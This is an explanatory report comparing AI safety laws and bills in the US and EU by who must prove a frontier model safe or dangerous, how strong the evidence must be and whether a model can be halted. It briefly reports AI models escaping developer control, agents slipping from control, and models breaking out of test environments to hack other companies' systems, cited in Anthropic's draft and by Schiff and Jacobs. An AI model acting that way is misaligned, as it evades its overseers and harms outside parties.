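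The Medicare breach happened in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. If OpenAI knew about the breach at the time, the government would have heard almost three months earlier under a duty to report within three days. Such a duty would not have required anyone to agree on the chance of a catastrophe.

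## Where do AI laws and bills put the burden of proof?

A duty to report accidents requires developers only to provide information. Some AI laws and bills go further and require them to show that their models are safe enough, while others leave it to the government to show that a model is dangerous. The table compares a California bill that never became law, two state laws, the European Union's AI Act and five proposals for the US Congress, as they stood in early December 2026. It shows what triggers a duty, who must show what, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens to a model while the matter is unsettled.

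| Text | Trigger | Who must show what | Standard | While the matter is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Training with over 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developer: its safety plan and tests. State: that the developer broke the law | Reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer decides, and the state can sue |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for companies with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developer: its safety plan, test results and serious incidents | Honest disclosure, with no set level of safety | The model stays in use |
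| RAISE Act, New York (final form) | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | The model stays in use |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Over 10^25 operations | Developer: that it has assessed and reduced the risks | Adequate compliance, usually through a code of practice | The model stays in use unless the European Commission steps in |
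| Senate draft (September 2026) | The most advanced capabilities | Developer: that it is taking reasonable steps | Reasonableness | The government can block some models, and the developer can sue |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Developer: its safeguards, to a licensed verifier. Government: an imminent catastrophic risk, if it wants a halt | For the verifier, benefits above risks. For a halt, "adequate evidence" | The model stays in use unless the government orders a halt, which applies at once |
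| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Advanced models | Developer: that the model deserves approval | Enough to satisfy the regulator | The developer waits |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier models, before internal or outside use | Developer: that the model meets federal standards | Standards that the government sets | The government can block release |
| Anthropic's draft (October 2026) | Frontier models | Government: an imminent catastrophic risk | Enough to persuade a judge | The model stays in use |

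### The bill that California's governor vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In the first version, a developer could avoid most of the duties only if it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had hazardous capabilities, which nearly required proof of safety. By August, after amendments that Anthropic and others had requested, the bill required reasonable care instead. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, test the model and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have had to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.

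The final bill gave developers a burden of production but left the burden of persuasion with the state. The attorney general would have had to convince a court that a developer had broken the law. In most cases, the state could have sought fines only if the breach had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Much of the public argument about the bill was about its first version.

In August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047. Casper and colleagues later compared their letter with old statements about tobacco and climate change. The members wrote that methods for testing AI were still in their infancy, that the bill relied on federal guidance nobody had yet written, and that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes while neglecting present harms such as disinformation. Their point about testing is the strongest,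 because a developer cannot meet a standard that no known test can measure. It is a weaker objection to a duty of reasonable care, which depends on the methods available at the time.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, though he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model for risky purposes. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

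The danger of small models is a reason for a law that covers them too, and hardly a reason to leave large models alone. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The two decisions are easier to reconcile given what each bill demanded. A crude threshold does little harm when the duty it triggers is light, since a company covered by mistake only has to publish some documents.

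### Disclosure without a safety standard

Under SB 53, developers must tell the public how they manage catastrophic risk, but they choose how much risk to accept. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report the results of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, and the law protects whistleblowers, as TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025) explains.

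Suppose a company's framework permitted the release of any model with less than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The company would comply as long as it published that limit and kept to it. A second company with a limit of one in a million would break the law if it ignored that limit, even if its model were far safer than the first company's. The law therefore holds cautious developers to stricter limits than lax ones, which gives developers some reason to promise less. But customers, journalists and legislators can read and compare the frameworks, which discourages developers from setting lax limits.

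The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

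In both states, the substantive rule failed and the process rules survived. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging, in the United States and abroad, on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. None of these laws settles what an adequate framework would contain, and neither state can keep a model off the market just because nobody knows whether it is safe.

### The European Union's presumption

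The EU's AI Act comes closer to reversing the burden of proof, though only on one point. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole European market. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. If the developer does not convince the Commission, the presumption stands.

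Once a model is in this category, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing the model. The Commission can ask for information, test the model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Under the Act's timetable, these duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

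Most leading developers rely on the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025. Signatories to its safety chapter decide in advance which risks they will accept and promise not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. They send the Commission a report on the model that explains their reasons. This report amounts to a short safety case, but the developer still sets most of the standard it has to meet. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

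The text of the EU's AI Act does not name the precautionary principle, though people often call the Act precautionary. The EU's treaties mention the principle only in connection with the environment, but European courts have extended it to health and consumer protection. The Act defines risk as ordinary risk assessment does, by combining how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. It requires little or nothing for most uses of AI.

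Some parts of the Act are nonetheless precautionary. It bans certain practices outright, such as some kinds of social scoring, and a company cannot get an exemption by proving its product harmless. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems must document that the systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, though many suppliers assess their own compliance. In Randall's scheme of threat, evidence and remedy, the rules for the largest models combine a grave threat, weak evidence and a moderate remedy. The evidence is weak because the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model can do. This combination is closer to Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration than to the Wingspread statement.

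The high-risk rules also show that a burden of proof can be postponed when nobody is ready to judge the evidence. Most of the rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that suppliers would have used to show compliance were late. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed the duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for uses such as hiring, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI in products such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Suppliers can sell the systems in the meantime without meeting the new duties, whereas a strict version of the precautionary principle would have postponed the sales.

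### The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits and risks

Congress had passed none of the federal proposals by early December 2026. In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a bill that would give developers a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable steps against catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove that it was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the government could block some releases, that a company could challenge the decision in federal court, and that the negotiators had not agreed on who would run the tests. A power to request proof would clearly put the burden of production on the developer, but the burden of persuasion would depend on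 the bill's wording, which the negotiators had not published. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, saw almost no chance of action before the November elections.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and register with the Commerce Department. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation.

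Hadfield and her co-authors wanted a registry and a ban on unregistered models. The bill has both, but the registration form covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not its models. Information about danger would come from the bill's other duties. The fine for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years.

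The verifier has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Under Kaplow's rule for licences, the chance of a catastrophe must be below the benefit divided by the harm. If a catastrophe would do $500 billion of harm, a model with benefits of $20 billion would pass only with a chance below 4 per cent. For a model with benefits of $100 billion, the limit would be 20 per cent.

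The test compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a model can pass without cheap precautions. Suppose the model worth $100 billion has a 10 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. The expected harm is $50 billion, so the model passes. A $50 million safeguard that removed 5 per cent of the risk would save $2.5 billion on average, fifty times its cost, but the developer would not need it to pass. A rule that also required every safeguard worth more than its cost would close this gap. The published test also does not distinguish between those who gain and those who bear the risk, so large profits for a developer's customers could offset a danger to people who never use the model.

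The bill is less clear about what follows a bad verdict than about the test. The developer must explain within two weeks what it will do about the faults, and the verifier then says whether it thinks that is enough. The bill itself does not forbid releasing a model that falls short, though regulations under it could require corrections. The verifier risks more, because it can lose its licence if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy.

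The bill also sets a burden of proof for people injured by an AI catastrophe. They could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence", which is stricter than the usual civil standard. Without this protection, few firms might risk inspecting a frontier developer. But it leaves the officials who issue licences as almost the only threat to a careless verifier, so the scheme depends on their willingness to revoke licences.

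### Halting a model before or after a hearing

The FRONTIER Act lets the commerce secretary order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The order then applies as soon as the developer receives it.

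A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the secretary may have chosen the hearing officer, so the government may not have to persuade anyone independent. A final order requires a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. A court can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in effect during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

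The government therefore has the burden of proof, but it can stop the model before meeting that burden. The expiry dates guard against a temporary pause becoming permanent. If officials do nothing, the restriction ends without the developer having to prove its model safe.

Anthropic's draft bill uses almost the same definition of a catastrophe but reverses the order of events. Politico obtained and published the confidential text in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with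 the Commerce Department and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment. A judge in Washington would then decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Whether a model is halted before or after a court rules can make a large difference. Suppose a halt costs $10 million a day and the court takes 30 days to decide, so halting the model during the case costs $300 million. Suppose also that, if the alarm is real, leaving the model running for that month carries a 5 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster, an expected loss of $5 billion. Halting before the ruling is then better if more than 6 per cent of alarms are real. If the court decided in three days, both losses would fall to about a tenth. The threshold would stay at 6 per cent, but Congress's choice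 of rule would matter much less.

The figures don't include the harm officials could do by misusing this power. An administration could halt the model of a company it disliked, and 45 days is a long time in a competitive industry. Requiring a judge's agreement in advance helps protect against such misuse. The requirement works least well when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because copies can't be recalled if the judgment comes a week later. A law could let a judge issue a temporary order within hours and hold the full hearing later, as courts already do in other urgent cases.

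The draft's critics thought it protected developers too much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make preventing a dangerous release legally harder than it is under current law. Any bill that creates one official way to stop a model can have this effect if it closes the others. The FRONTIER Act also closes them, since its emergency orders would be the only way federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But it gives officials a quicker power in exchange.

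Anthropic's spokesperson described the draft bill as "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that keeps a model off the market if there is doubt about it. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Private verification organisations would do much of the assessment, as under the FRONTIER Act.

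The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) confirms that both documents belong to the same proposal. Maloy, the only Republican among the three, put the burden on developers, saying that companies building the most powerful systems should "be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use.

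In other respects, the draft goes further than a licence. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and set a minimum level of human oversight, which could rule out fully automated AI research, according to Hashim and colleagues. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harmed outsiders. Most of these provisions would take effect after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. Until the standards applied, the burden of proof would stay roughly where it is now.

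How well an approval requirement works depends on the people who carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a similar scheme that depends on CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

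Suppose those five developers each submit ten models a year and the regulator can examine only 40. Ten models will be waiting after one year and 20 after two. If developers can't release a model until the regulator approves it, they have to hold back safe models along with dangerous ones, and the law becomes a partial ban that legislators didn't vote for. If models are approved automatically after a deadline, ten a year are released without examination. Congress could avoid both results by funding more staff, or by requiring approval only for models with certain dangerous abilities, as the EU does for very hazardous chemicals.

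The three bills still under consideration in December would all let states keep their own stronger laws, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That version was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not formally joined her. Hashim and colleagues call the revision the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

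### Who supports which rule

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including incident reports, independent assessment and alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment. It also backed four California bills, hoping that state laws would become a basis for a federal one. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, writes that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and that OpenAI had earlier pushed to toughen a California law it originally opposed. A leading developer may easily pay for such tests and welcome the burden they place on its rivals. The tests could still be worth having, but this incentive is a reason for someone other than OpenAI to write them.

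A week later, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations made that demand in their letter to Senate leaders. They wanted mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They accepted that voluntary agreements had made companies more open, but wrote that companies still decide how open to be.

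Supporters of the FRONTIER Act are less confident that a government can write good standards. Andrew Freedman, who heads the advocacy organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He therefore prefers competing private verifiers who answer for real-world results. His objection to fixed rules is sound, but because developers choose whom to hire, competition can also reward the most lenient verifiers. The July bill's threat to verifiers' licences is meant to prevent this.

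Much of the opposition to the same bill had little to do with verifiers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objected that it overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called its June predecessor the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. This dispute also affects the burden of proof, because a federal law that replaces stricter state laws can reduce developers' overall obligations even if it adds federal duties.

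Some opponents of licensing reject approval before release for reasons that don't depend on AI being safe. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that licences would concentrate AI in a few companies, and Hanson expects that no committee with the power to approve releases would ever be satisfied. Both arguments apply much less to an emergency order that expires after 90 days, so someone could consistently support the FRONTIER Act's halting power and oppose the MONITOR Act. Under a ban, a developer would have nothing to prove. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026), which surveyed Senate bills that had no date for a vote.

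Some politicians have changed sides since 2024. Scott Peters, one of the eight members of Congress who asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, is a sponsor of the July FRONTIER Act. The evidence had also changed, so he may have switched sides without changing his mind about the burden of proof.

### "Precautionary" as a reason and as an insult

The EU's Code of Practice has the clearest example of precaution used as a justification. Its safety chapter recognises the importance of the precautionary principle for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. It therefore says developers should consider where research and adoption are heading when they identify risks. In effect, they must look for dangers that later models might pose, even if their current ones do not. The Code does not say they should stop until those dangers have gone.

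In the United States, "precautionary" is more often an accusation. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen listed the precautionary principle among the enemies of progress and claimed that it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, has long contrasted it with "permissionless innovation", under which people may try new things unless someone makes a strong case against doing so. Both are criticizing a strong version of the principle. Their criticism fits the MONITOR Act fairly well, since developers would need permission under it. It does not fit SB 53, which lets developers release whatever they like but requires them to explain themselves.

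American sponsors seldom use the word "precaution" to defend their bills. The July text of the FRONTIER Act mentions "precautions" only in requiring officials to guard confidential reports. Schiff comes closer to a precautionary argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), where he says that Congress cannot wait and points to its failure to regulate social media in time. But he also cites developers who have already lost control of AI agents. Jacobs likewise argues from harm that has already happened. She defends the SAFE AI Act, which would put one of the heaviest burdens on developers of any bill in Congress, by saying that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".
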